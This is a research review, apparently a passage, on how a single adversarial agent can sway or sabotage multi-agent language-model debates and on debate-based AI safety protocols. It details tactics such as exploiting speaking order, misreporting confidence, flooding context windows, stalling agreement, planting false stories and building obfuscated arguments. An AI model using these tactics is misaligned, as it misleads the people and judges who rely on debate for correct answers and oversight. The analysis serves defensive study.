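The size of the effect varied widely. With these same two models on one set of graduate-level questions, Flash won 80% of disagreements when it spoke first and 22% when it spoke last. Order mattered more between models of similar ability. On average, the stronger model was 21 points more accurate than the weaker one when working alone, and speaking first raised its share of won disagreements by 21 points. Xu and colleagues' regression implies a gain of about 29 points for models of equal ability, although this extrapolates beyond most of their pairings. An adversary running on the same model as its honest peers would have roughly the same ability as them.

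None of Xu and colleagues' agents was adversarial, and speaking order had only a small effect on accuracy: 68.8% with the stronger agent first and 66.4% with it last. About 45% of questions led to a disagreement that one side clearly won, so a 21-point shift changes the winner on roughly nine questions in a hundred. Many of those changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another, since the stronger agent was sometimes wrong and the weaker ones sometimes right. An adversary always defends a wrong answer, so every disagreement it wins produces an error.

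In the same experiment, the two weaker agents were copies of one model, so without discussion they would have outvoted the stronger agent in almost every disagreement. With discussion, the stronger agent won most disagreements from either position. Much of this is debate working as intended, because the agent that prevailed was usually better informed. But a capable adversary could benefit from the same willingness to defer.

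Instructing the stronger agent to challenge others and resist changing its answer also raised its share of won disagreements, by 9.6 points, while instructing it to accommodate others lowered that share by 11.1 points. Giving the first instruction to the two weaker agents lowered the stronger agent's influence by 4.8 points and the group's accuracy by 2.4 points. This is the closest case to an adversary, because the weaker agents were wrong more often. Refusing to change an answer uses no extra tokens, so a token cap cannot limit it.

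### The advantage of appearing last

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* found an advantage at the opposite end. In its experiments, ten agents first answered independently, then each read the others' answers in an order the experimenters controlled and answered again.

Putting the correct answers at the end of the list raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on logic puzzles from 70.4% to 81.8%, and the smaller 3B version's from 41.2% to 64.0%. GPT-4o-mini gained 3.2 points. Qwen-plus already scored 94% on these puzzles and did not improve, but it gained 4.4 points on harder ones about geometric shapes. Arranging the list this way required the answer key, so the gains measure the effect of position and are not available to someone who does not know the answers.

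In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B read forty correct solutions to a puzzle, followed by a growing number of wrong ones. With no wrong solutions, it answered correctly 98% to 100% of the time on each of the three puzzles. Adding ten wrong solutions at the end reduced this to 50%, 52% and 20%, although a majority vote over the same fifty solutions would have picked the correct answer. With forty of each, the model was right at most 4% of the time when the wrong solutions came last, and 78% to 100% of the time when the correct ones did. This is limited evidence, because it comes from three puzzles and a small model, and few debates involve fifty agents.

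Keeping the agents in fixed positions gave about the same average accuracy as shuffling them, but fixed positions can still be unsafe if one agent is an adversary. Honest agents' mistakes can occur in any position, so the advantage of speaking last averages out over many questions. An adversary that always spoke last would have that advantage in every debate.

People running a real debate don't know which answer is right, so *Key Decision-Makers* proposes that the answer agreeing with the most others go last. This raised accuracy by as much as 9.6 points for one model, though usually by less than 4. The rule relies on agreement as a sign of truth, so adversaries that all gave the same wrong answer could get the last place whenever they were the largest group.

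### How both results can be true

Xu and colleagues changed when an agent writes, and so what every later agent has read before it answers, whereas *Key Decision-Makers* changed only where finished answers appear in a prompt. An early speaker can shape what the others write, while the last answer in a list is the one the reader has seen most recently when it has to respond.

Both advantages could operate in the same debate. In a sequential debate, the last speaker's message is the most recent one when the next round begins, but by then the last speaker may have adopted the first speaker's answer. Even if agents write simultaneously, so that no one speaks first, their messages must be listed in some order. Experimenters could separate the effects by running a sequential debate in which each agent reads the earlier messages in shuffled order.

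Xu and colleagues' result also includes some pressure from being outnumbered. When the stronger agent spoke last, it had just read responses from two agents that usually agreed with each other, whereas when it spoke first, the second speaker had read only one opinion. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how much a single weak or hostile agent would gain from speaking first.

An early lead can be hard to reverse. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had teams of models solve puzzles in which each character is a truth-teller, a liar or a spy who may do either. When an agent shared a wrong answer with the majority, it seldom corrected itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 3.6% of such cases on one team, GPT-5 mini in 30.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 34.4%. Part of the reason must be that agents tend to share mistakes on the harder parts of a puzzle. Even so, an adversary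 in a panel of three needs only one convert for a majority, and would probably keep it.

Wu and colleagues also report that "debate order" had no significant effect on accuracy. They use the term for the order in which the agents discuss the characters in a puzzle, and they compared a fixed order with one that the agents chose. The result doesn't contradict either order study, because the comparison didn't test which agent speaks first or whose answer appears last.

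Their finding on stated confidence is more relevant. Letting agents see one another's confidence scores raised accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (standard error 1.7), so the true effect could be zero or a modest gain. Those agents had no reason to misreport their confidence, as an adversary would. Misreporting could also change where a message appears. If a program lists messages by confidence, as in *The Cost of Consensus*, claiming 100 would put an adversary at or near the top, which *Key Decision-Makers* found to be the weaker position. The high score might make up for that, but neither study tested the combination.

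### When and why the reader changes its mind

*Who Convinced Whom?* suggests that agents often decide before they have weighed a peer's message carefully, which may limit how much extra room to reason protects them. In the experiment, three copies of a small open model debated for three rounds. As a control, the same agents reconsidered their answers for three rounds without seeing one another's. For every change of answer, the experimenters then went back to the point where the agent had read its input but had not yet written any reasoning, and made it choose an option immediately.

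| Model | Immediate choice matched the later answer, after reading peers | Same, in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

About half or more of the changes in debate were thus predictable before the agent started writing. *Who Convinced Whom?* concludes that in many turns the agent has already made a decision, which its written reasoning then elaborates. For these models, allowing more tokens for the reply would often be too late to prevent a harmful change.

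These early decisions may be easy to disturb. On Qwen3.5-9B, the experimenters inserted text before the agent had to choose. Neutral filler made little difference, but reasoning that the same model had written about another question cut the gap between debate and control from 43.0 to 4.6 points. The unrelated reasoning may have weakened the peers' influence or merely confused the model. The result comes from one small model, and models trained to think at length before answering could behave differently.

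The experimenters also separated the components of messages and concluded that a peer's reasoning influences the reader more than its bare answer, although the balance differs between models. This agrees with the length experiment, in which longer arguments did more harm. It fits less well with Nilayam and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the argument hardly matters, but they based that conclusion on a panel on which the attack barely worked.

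Models respond to a message's stated source as well as its argument. A statement about a source's track record affected all three models' preferences more than a professional title did. Identical text also had a different effect when the experimenters labelled it as the reading model's own instead of another agent's. An adversary could claim a good track record in a dozen words, which would fit under almost any length cap. Whether the claim would work as well in the adversary's own message as in an experimenter's label is an open question.

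### Preparation outside the cap

If a short message can change a reader's mind, an adversary benefits from using private compute to choose that message. It can write many drafts and send only the best, as the adversary did in one variant of the attack by Amayuelas and colleagues.

A simple model shows how much writing more drafts could help. Suppose that nothing will change the reader's mind on half of all questions, and that on the other half each draft has an independent 10% chance of doing so. If the adversary can tell which drafts would succeed, one draft works on 5% of questions, the best of ten works on 33%, and the best of fifty works on just under 50%, which is the most that any number of drafts could achieve. The real gain would be smaller, because drafts resemble one another and the adversary can only guess how the reader will respond.

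Using a more capable model is another way to increase the computation behind each public token. Ko and colleagues tested this by changing the adversaries' model while limiting their reasons to one sentence. Better models' reasons were typically less than ten words longer. When a Qwen2.5-7B agent made the decision and three of its five peers were adversarial, replacing 7B adversaries with 14B ones lowered accuracy from 29.9% to 22.6% on the academic questions and from 46.4% to 28.0% on questions about whether a task needed an outside tool. The number of turns and the required format stayed the same.

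With only one adversary, the choice of adversary model usually mattered less. On the tool questions, accuracy was 57.8% against a 7B adversary and 56.4% against a 14B one, but 48.1% against Google's Gemma 3 12B. When the deciding agent was itself the 14B model, a better adversary made almost no difference. Accuracy on the academic questions stayed between 46.5% and 46.9% against each of six adversary models, including GPT-4o. Extra capability therefore helped mainly when the deciding agent was weak or the adversary was part of a majority, much as with the other forms of influence in these experiments.

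The most capable adversary was not always the most effective. Against the 7B agent, three Qwen2.5-14B adversaries did more damage than three GPT-4o ones on the academic and tool questions, but GPT-4o did more on the bias questions. With Gemma 3 12B as the deciding agent, three adversaries running on the same model lowered its accuracy on the bias questions to 76.3%, compared with 85.6% for three GPT-4o adversaries. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more easily persuaded by arguments from their own family. If so, an attacker who knows which model is deciding could prepare by choosing a related one, which would be easy if the whole panel ran on one model.

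Instructions about style can also change a message's effect without making it much longer. Ko and colleagues told three adversaries to stress their expertise, to argue from logic and evidence, or to appeal to emotion. These instructions did not increase the adversaries' effect on the 7B agent and sometimes backfired. The 14B agent lost up to 7 more points on bias questions when the text did not contain the answer, but no more when it did. Length had the reverse pattern for the 14B agent, so a defence against long messages would not necessarily protect it against short ones written in these styles.

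These adversaries worked from prompts with little other preparation, and Ko and colleagues note that models trained specifically to mislead could produce stronger attacks. Training might also remove the reluctance GPT-4o showed when Amayuelas and colleagues told it to defend wrong answers. The measured effects therefore probably understate how much preparation could influence the deciding agents in these studies, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. It is harder to infer how a well-prepared adversary would fare against today's models, because both the attackers and the models reading their arguments have improved.

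## Can one agent use up the room or time that the others need?

An adversary can make a debate fail without convincing anyone. It can use up the space that honest agents need in their context windows to work out an answer, or the rounds that the group needs to finish. This is a kind of denial of service, an attack that stops a system from working by exhausting a resource it needs. The colluders that Liu and colleagues tested had a different aim, and their debates used fewer tokens than usual.

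### What a long message costs the group

In a debate where each of n agents reads only the others' latest messages, n − 1 agents read each message. A 1,000-token message in a panel of five therefore adds 4,000 tokens of reading in total.

Agents have more to read when the program keeps the whole transcript. In *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculate that K agents read K²LR(R − 1)/2 tokens in total over R rounds if messages average L tokens and every agent rereads everything, including its own messages, each round. Three agents debating for five rounds write 15 messages but read the equivalent of 90 messages. Together, they read each token from the opening round 12 times and never read those from the last round, so an adversary can waste the most reading by writing more at the start.

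Wu, Sun and colleagues ran debates of this size on grade-school maths, using four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The agents read 59,000 to 67,000 tokens per question. By the fifth round, the debate history no longer fitted in the Qwen model's context window. Summarising the history after each round cut the number of tokens read by about 70%, but the debates took about 6% longer because a model had to write the summaries.

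A broader comparison gives similar results. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine independent answers, using 23 open models. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total, mostly because of rereading, and took 1.6 times as long.

The sender's financial advantage may be small, because providers often charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes. If reading costs a quarter as much, a message costs four readers together about as much to read as it cost the sender to write, unless the sender pastes in text it prepared earlier. Cheaper tokens still take up just as much room in every reader's context window.

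### How reading leaves less room to think

Nguyen and colleagues turned this loss of room into a prediction of accuracy. Their token-budget theory starts from the thinking room g, which is what remains of the window (W) after the question (q), the fixed overhead (c) and the messages of the other n − 1 agents. The agent's accuracy then depends on g:

accuracy = p_max · g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

p_max is the accuracy the agent would reach with unlimited room, g₀ is the room at which it reaches half of that accuracy, and κ sets how steeply accuracy rises around g₀. Nguyen and colleagues estimated these three numbers by cutting off a single agent's output at various lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens and recording how often the agent was right. The resulting curve is S-shaped because an agent with far too little room almost never finishes a solution, and more room doesn't help once the agent has plenty.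 g₀ is roughly the length of a typical solution. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school maths, g₀ was 256 tokens and the model's median answer was 264 tokens long.

One long message could sharply lower the other agents' accuracy, as the same model's figures for competition maths show. For these problems, p_max is 67.6%, g₀ is 433 and κ is 3.7, with an average question of 146 tokens and an overhead of 64. Suppose that four agents each have a 2,000-token window and that one of them is an adversary. If everyone writes 320 tokens, each honest agent would have 830 left after the question, the overhead and the others' messages, and would be right about 62% of the time. If the adversary writes 900 tokens instead, each honest agent would have 250 left and would be right about 8% of the time.

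| Length of the adversary's message | 320 tokens | 500 tokens | 700 tokens | 900 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agents' room, 2,000-token window | 830 | 650 | 450 | 250 |
| Honest agents' accuracy, 2,000-token window | 62% | 55% | 36% | 8% |
| Honest agents' accuracy, 6,500-token window | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

These figures are calculated from published parameters, because Nguyen and colleagues did not test an adversary. The calculation stays within the range they measured, and one of their cutoffs for the agent's output was 256 tokens, close to the 250 in the last column.

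The calculation doesn't depend on the message's content, which could be entirely true or just filler. Compared with a normal message, the 900-token one takes up as much extra room as nearly two more peers would, without adding their votes.

A vote would not solve this problem. At least two of the three honest agents have to be right to outvote the adversary. If their errors were independent, this would happen on 68% of questions when the adversary writes 320 tokens and on 2% when it writes 900. But copies of this model tend to fail on the same competition problems (correlation about 0.68), which would bring both results closer to the single agent's 62% and 8%. Agents that run out of room may also give no answer, and the adversary could then win with only its own vote.

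Reading the other agents' messages could make up for the lost room by giving an honest agent something useful. Nguyen and colleagues derive how much the messages must raise p_max to outweigh the loss. In the example, three ordinary messages would have to raise it by about 6 points. With the 900-token message, no increase would be enough, because p_max would have to exceed 100%. In their tests on two models and two tasks, reading one peer's message with the room held constant changed accuracy by between −3.8 and +4.1 points.

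### Why a bigger window is not always enough

The larger window in the table protects the honest agents only because the adversary's message stays short. An adversary with the same window as everyone else could write more. Suppose each honest agent has just written h tokens. After reading those messages, the adversary has W − q − c − (n − 1)h tokens left to write with. If it uses them all, each honest agent has exactly h tokens left in the next round, regardless of W.

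With h at 320, the honest agents in the example would answer correctly about 17% of the time, whether their windows held 2,000 tokens or 6,500. To bring h to 320 in the larger window, the adversary would need to send a message of 5,330 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues limited agents to 2,048 generated tokens per turn, which would have ruled out a message that long. A large window therefore helps if the per-turn cap is well below it, but if the cap grows with the window, the adversary can fill the extra space.

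The timing of the attack matters when the window is small. In a 2,000-token window, the adversary can send 900 tokens only in the opening round, when it has no messages to read. Once each honest agent has written 320 tokens, the adversary has room for at most 830.

### Crowding among honest agents

Honest agents can also crowd one another out, as Nguyen and colleagues found. In their most extreme setting, eight agents each had a 1,200-token window, too small to hold seven messages of 320 tokens. Each agent was given a minimum of 64 tokens to write with. Qwen2.5-7B solved none of the grade-school problems, compared with 87% for a single agent with enough room, and Falcon3-7B solved 9%, compared with 81%. Raising the minimum to 512 tokens restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

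Long prompts can cause errors in other ways, such as by burying the question. To test this, the experimenters moved the question from before the peers' messages to after them. This changed accuracy by less than one point on average across all the window and group sizes they tried, so lack of room is the better explanation.

An agent's own text can do the same harm. When a single agent reread and revised its draft in the smallest window, its accuracy after two revisions was lower for every model and task, by 1.3 to 44.3 points. The largest loss was for Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths.

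Lack of room also helps explain why voting without discussion did so well against debate in these experiments. With 1,200-token windows, voting led by 42 points on average, or by 14 points excluding the settings where agents had only the minimum room. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school maths, the lead was less than one point at 6,000 tokens and indistinguishable from zero from 6,000 to 32,000 tokens.

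The theory assumes that reading and writing draw on the same window. If a system reserves a fixed amount of room for each agent's output, a peer's long message can't crowd out that output. The five models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and their solutions were short, with g₀ ranging from 137 to 478 tokens.

Models that reason for longer could run out of room even in much larger windows. Ferreira and colleagues found that a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off some Qwen3 and Nemotron models partway through hard science questions. Accuracy in the formula depends only on κ, p_max and the ratio of g to g₀. If a model has the same κ but typically needs 17,000 tokens, limiting it to 10,000 would therefore reduce its accuracy by the same proportion as limiting Qwen2.5-7B to 250. It is unknown whether newer models have the same κ.

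### Full windows and empty answers

Ferreira and colleagues ran into this problem by accident. Five of their models sometimes reasoned for tens of thousands of tokens per turn, in context windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. As the transcripts grew, the agents ran out of room and returned empty final answers, which counted as wrong. In debates among seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, between 93% and 100% of final-round answers were empty on three of the five tasks.

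Enlarging the window fixed this. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, debates with Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% with a 16,000-token window and 82% with a 131,000-token one. Two models in the window experiment already had enough room, and their accuracy stayed about the same at every window size.

The overflow was easy to mistake for poor reasoning. Debate initially appeared to trail voting by 1.84 points across 276 comparisons, but the difference was 0.06 points after Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates with larger context windows. If an adversary deliberately caused the same failure, an operator who saw honest agents failing to answer might blame those agents' models.

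Ferreira and colleagues recommend a context window at least as large as the number of agents times the number of rounds times the per-turn token budget. Some of their models had a thinking budget of 40,960 tokens, so three such agents debating for three rounds would need about 369,000 tokens, nearly three times the window that was enough in practice. The smaller window presumably worked because honest agents seldom use their whole budget. An adversary could use its whole budget every turn, so a window that is large enough for typical debates may be too small for an attacked one.

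How easily an adversary could fill the other agents' context windows depends on what the program copies between agents. Hidden reasoning takes up room there only if the program passes it on. If its reasoning stays private, the adversary would have to fill the windows with its public messages, which the program could prevent by cutting them short.

### Facts that drop out of the discussion

A group can also lose information when its members have plenty of room. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by splitting the background to a disputed question into short factual statements and giving each agent only some of them. They used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 marked facts as critical if they could affect the answer, and after each round it checked which facts still appeared in any agent's message. The agents were copies of GPT-4.1,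 Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen 3.5 Flash.

The agents' opening statements together contained nearly all the critical facts. After three rounds of discussion, between 22% and 73% of these had disappeared, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whom. With GPT-4.1 on the news stories, the loss was 67.8 points when every agent read every other, compared with 19.2 points when the agents rewrote their own statements for three rounds without reading anyone else's. Discussion therefore added almost 49 points to the loss.

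A shortage of room is unlikely to be the main cause, because agents that read fewer peers did no better on the news stories. GPT-4.1 lost slightly more than 72 points when the agents formed a chain or a tree, in which each agent reads only its neighbours. The choice of model made a larger difference than the number of peers each agent read. When every agent read every other, Gemini lost 35 points on the news stories and Qwen lost 28. GPT-4.1 wrote the shortest summaries of the three in a separate test, which may partly explain its larger loss.

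The experiment's design made facts easy to lose. After the opening statement, an agent saw the question, its own last message and the messages of the agents it could read, but not its original list of facts. It then had to state its updated view in one paragraph. A fact that every agent left out in the same round was permanently lost. In most question-answering debates, the full question stays in every prompt, so this kind of loss is a greater risk when agents hold different evidence, such as separate documents.

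Lost facts can lead to wrong conclusions. Wan and colleagues also selected moral dilemmas on which people largely agreed and which a single model judged correctly when given the full story. After agents with partial information discussed these dilemmas, the majority was wrong on 19.2%.

The most relevant test for an adversary used GPT-4.1 and the news stories. One agent received a false story instead of real facts and was told to take the opposite side from the others. After three rounds, the honest agents' messages contained only 19.3% of the critical facts. Wan and colleagues compare this with 46.5% in discussions without the adversary, but their main results give that figure for the moral dilemmas and 32.2% for the news stories. The adversary's presence was therefore associated with a further loss of about 13 points, rather than the 27 implied by their comparison.

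The false story also persuaded some of the honest agents. It appeared in 37.4% of their final statements, although GPT-4.1 recognised every false story when it had the full article. Meanwhile, the group lost facts that could have refuted the story. The test can't show how much of this loss came from the false story taking up space in the discussion and how much came from honest agents changing sides and dropping facts that no longer supported their position.

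### Debates that never finish

An adversary can waste time as well as room if the debate continues until the agents agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) studied this with a game in which agents had to settle on a number. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short public explanation, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success if all the honest agents had settled on the same number and one of them had started with it.

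Even without an adversary, agents succeeded at this in only 41.6% of 600 games. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. A warning that malicious agents might be present also lowered success when there were none, from 75.4% to 59.1% for Qwen3-14B.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four adversaries to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran 25 games for each number of adversaries. Even one adversary sharply reduced the success rate. Most failed games ran out of time, and the group rarely stopped on an invalid result.

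The voting rule alone can't explain why one adversary had so much effect. In a group of nine, six votes are enough to end the game, so the eight honest agents could have ended it even if two of them had refused along with the adversary. The adversary must therefore have worked mainly by keeping the honest agents from agreeing on a number or from recognising that they had agreed. With three or four adversaries, ending the game takes eight votes, so every honest agent has to vote to stop.

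The instructions probably made this easier. One rule in the honest agents' prompt required all agents to propose the same number, although the win condition covered only the honest ones. An honest agent that followed the stricter rule would keep going as long as the adversary proposed a different number. The adversaries' instructions counted reaching the deadline without agreement as a win, so their stalling isn't surprising. Agreeing on an arbitrary number is also quite different from answering a question, where agents can work towards the same answer independently.

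Stalling wastes model calls. Each agent in the game makes two calls per round, one to propose a number and one to vote, so a game with nine agents that runs for all 50 rounds takes 900 calls and produces no agreement. Outside this game, *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that attacks that block agents and waste computing resources can spread from one agent to another.

Refusing to agree can't prolong a debate with a fixed number of rounds and a final vote, like the one Du and colleagues proposed. The risk is greater in designs that wait for agreement or let a judge call for another round, because an adversary can use up more turns and tokens just by continuing to disagree.

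## Does refuting a false claim take more compute than making it?

An adversary can also use up the other agents' tokens by making claims that they have to answer. If answering a claim takes more tokens than making it, equal token budgets favour the side that makes claims carelessly.

### Twenty claims and five refutations

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an honest agent and an adversary have 1,000 tokens each. A false claim takes 50 tokens to write, and a refutation takes 200 because it has to identify the claim, give evidence and explain the mistake. The adversary can therefore make 20 claims, but the honest agent can refute only 5 of them, which leaves 15 unrefuted.

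Giving both sides larger equal budgets doesn't reduce the share of claims left unanswered. With 10,000 tokens each, the adversary can make 200 claims and the honest side can refute 50, which leaves 150 unanswered. If a claim takes c tokens and a refutation takes r, the unanswered share is 1 − c/r, which is three quarters here at any budget. The honest side needs four times the adversary's tokens to answer everything. Four honest agents have that many between them, but they can answer every claim only if they divide the claims up. If they write simultaneously and each picks five of the 20 claims at random, about six go unanswered on average.

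The result also depends on the scoring rule. If a judge counts unrefuted claims, the adversary wins easily. If one exposed flaw decides the debate, the honest agent needs only one refutation, which takes 200 tokens, and can ignore the other 19 claims. Extra false claims then hurt the adversary, because each gives the honest agent another chance to find a flaw it can expose.

However, the honest agent has to know which claim to attack. Suppose 19 of the 20 claims are true, and checking one takes 200 tokens of private reasoning. An agent with 1,000 tokens for checking can examine five claims, so it finds the false one only 25% of the time. Finding a flaw can therefore take far more tokens than explaining it, and a limit on public tokens doesn't count the private tokens used to find it.

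### Narrowing the dispute to one step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a two-sided debate in which one exposed flaw is enough for the human judge to pick a winner. Their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting.

Irving and colleagues contrast their rule with competitive debating, where speakers lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. Human judges may find the rule unnatural, because they may still believe a debater's moving point after the opponent shows that a weaker one is misleading. The rule is also less suited to a case that combines several pieces of weak evidence, where a flaw in one piece may not matter much. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece and lose only if they overstate it.

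Their prime-counting example shows how a debate can narrow a large dispute. Suppose a claimant says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The claimant must also say how many are below 500,000. The count for at least one half must then be wrong, because two correct counts would add up to the correct total. The challenger picks a half with a wrong count, the claimant splits it again, and after about 20 splits only one number is left. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

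The challenger needs very few public tokens, since it only says which half is wrong at each move. But it has to know the correct counts, and counting very large ranges can take enormous computation. Irving and colleagues avoid this problem in their main theorem by assuming debaters with unlimited compute. With perfect play, a judge with modest compute can then decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, though possibly only after an immense time. The method also needs debaters of similar strength, because a much stronger liar might make false claims that its opponent cannot refute.

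"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. Debate raised this to 88.9% when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only to 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels, the figures in the same order were 48.2%, 85.2% and 59.7%. Having to commit to one false answer therefore made lying much harder. In most many-agent debates, an adversary can change its answer between rounds without penalty.

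### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) tested two-sided debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an obfuscated argument is wrong, but neither knows which step fails.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example asks whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge, has any prime factors. A quick test can prove that it does without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could also factor the number. They don't expect this example to defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing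 a number is far easier than factoring it. They found it harder to separate honest from dishonest arguments on the physics questions they studied.

A debater can follow their recipe for an obfuscated argument without knowing where the flaw is. It picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this many times. By the end, it either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible false claims to support a false conclusion. An adversary that followed this recipe would need little more compute than it takes to argue plausibly.

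A judge can't reject arguments just because they are long, since honest ones can be long too. One honest argument in the physics debates had about 30 steps, with less than half of it written out. High confidence in each step also isn't enough to trust the whole argument. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the whole argument is only 37% likely to be right. A dishonest debater can therefore attack a correct argument by saying it probably contains a mistake somewhere.

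Spot checks reveal little in either case. If a judge checks five steps in a 100-step argument with one flaw, there is a 95% chance of missing the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would reveal its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to invalidate it.

They did find remedies for tactics that take less effort. To deal with ambiguity, they let a debater question a copy of its opponent that was saved earlier and doesn't know how the debate has gone since. To stop a debater from returning to the same question forever, they deducted a small part of its score for choosing where the debate went next. But they had no remedy for obfuscation, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

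### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to make the claimant write out every step in a form that a person could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that an honest debater with limited compute can then beat an opponent with unlimited compute. The table gives the limits for a task of T steps when human judgements are consistent.

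| Participant | Limit |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | Compute grows roughly in proportion to T |
| Dishonest debater | None |
| Judge | Compute grows with the logarithm of T, and the number of human judgements stays fixed |

The claimant writes out the whole computation, the challenger points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the conclusion is wrong, at least one written step must be wrong too. The challenger can find it by going through the work, which takes about as much compute as doing the task. Unlimited compute doesn't help a dishonest claimant, because it can't make a wrong step correct.

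Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgements on which people disagree. In one example, a debater reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the study's method. If the opponent disputes the prediction, the judge asks human raters, and the debater wins if the share who find one is close enough to three quarters.

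This version needs a further condition, because small errors in many judgements can add up. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K points. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the task. But with K equal to 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. The number is so large because the proof uses generous margins, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer samples.

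The guarantee also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are sound. Above all, it assumes that the full argument is short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument a person could check may be impossibly long even when the AI's reasoning is short. A tight per-turn cap would cause the same problem even for shorter arguments, because the claimant couldn't write out the steps that make its errors easy to find.

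### Making the claimant find the error

When arguments are too long to write out, debaters have to go back to splitting claims into parts, which allows obfuscation. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented a protocol meant to prevent this. The main theorem in the first version of the proof contained an error, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrected by changing a definition.

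The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judges the last one. In each round, the program compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates for the subclaims. If the two differ, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the difference correctly and loses if it predicted the wrong direction. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

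Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. In ordinary two-sided debate, the challenger has to find the false one. Here, the estimator can instead give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true one, so the estimate will be off by only 0.1. If the prover splits that subclaim in the same way, the next error will probably be about 0.01. The prover gains little because it can't find the flaw in its own argument.

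This would also defeat a correct argument that depended on every subclaim, since an estimator could express a little doubt about each. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε in each subclaim leads to an error probability of at most ρε in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, so a 5% chance of error in each study leaves at most a 20% chance that the claim is wrong. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong, if exactly one step always failed.

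These limits apply even when errors are correlated, which matters because studies often share weaknesses. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* criticised the 2025 version for relying on independent pieces of evidence, although its author had not had the argument checked. The 2026 definition requires a conclusion to survive correlated errors as well.

Instability makes the protocol less useful, but it doesn't help a dishonest prover, which still loses on average. A correct proof that depends on every line may also lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could send mathematical claims to a proof-checking program and use debate for claims that rest on evidence.

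The guarantee that comparable compute suffices has three limits. First, the estimator's compute is a multiple of the prover's, and that multiple grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. Ignoring other factors, it is 64 for two subclaims, 32,768 for five and about a billion for ten, as in the example above. Second, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover may still win on some of them. Third, the proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructs it from the true answers, which would take exponential compute to obtain, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way.

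### How much the judge has to read

Even if the debaters can do the work, a judge may not have time to read it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits the judge needs to inspect. One debater again writes out the computation, and the other points to an error. If the computation consists of s simple logical operations, the judge reads about log₂(s) bits to locate the alleged error, then three more for the operation's claimed output and its two inputs.

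That comes to 23 bits for a computation with a million operations and 43 bits for one with a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that the judge can't read much less than this. If the answer to a question depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input.

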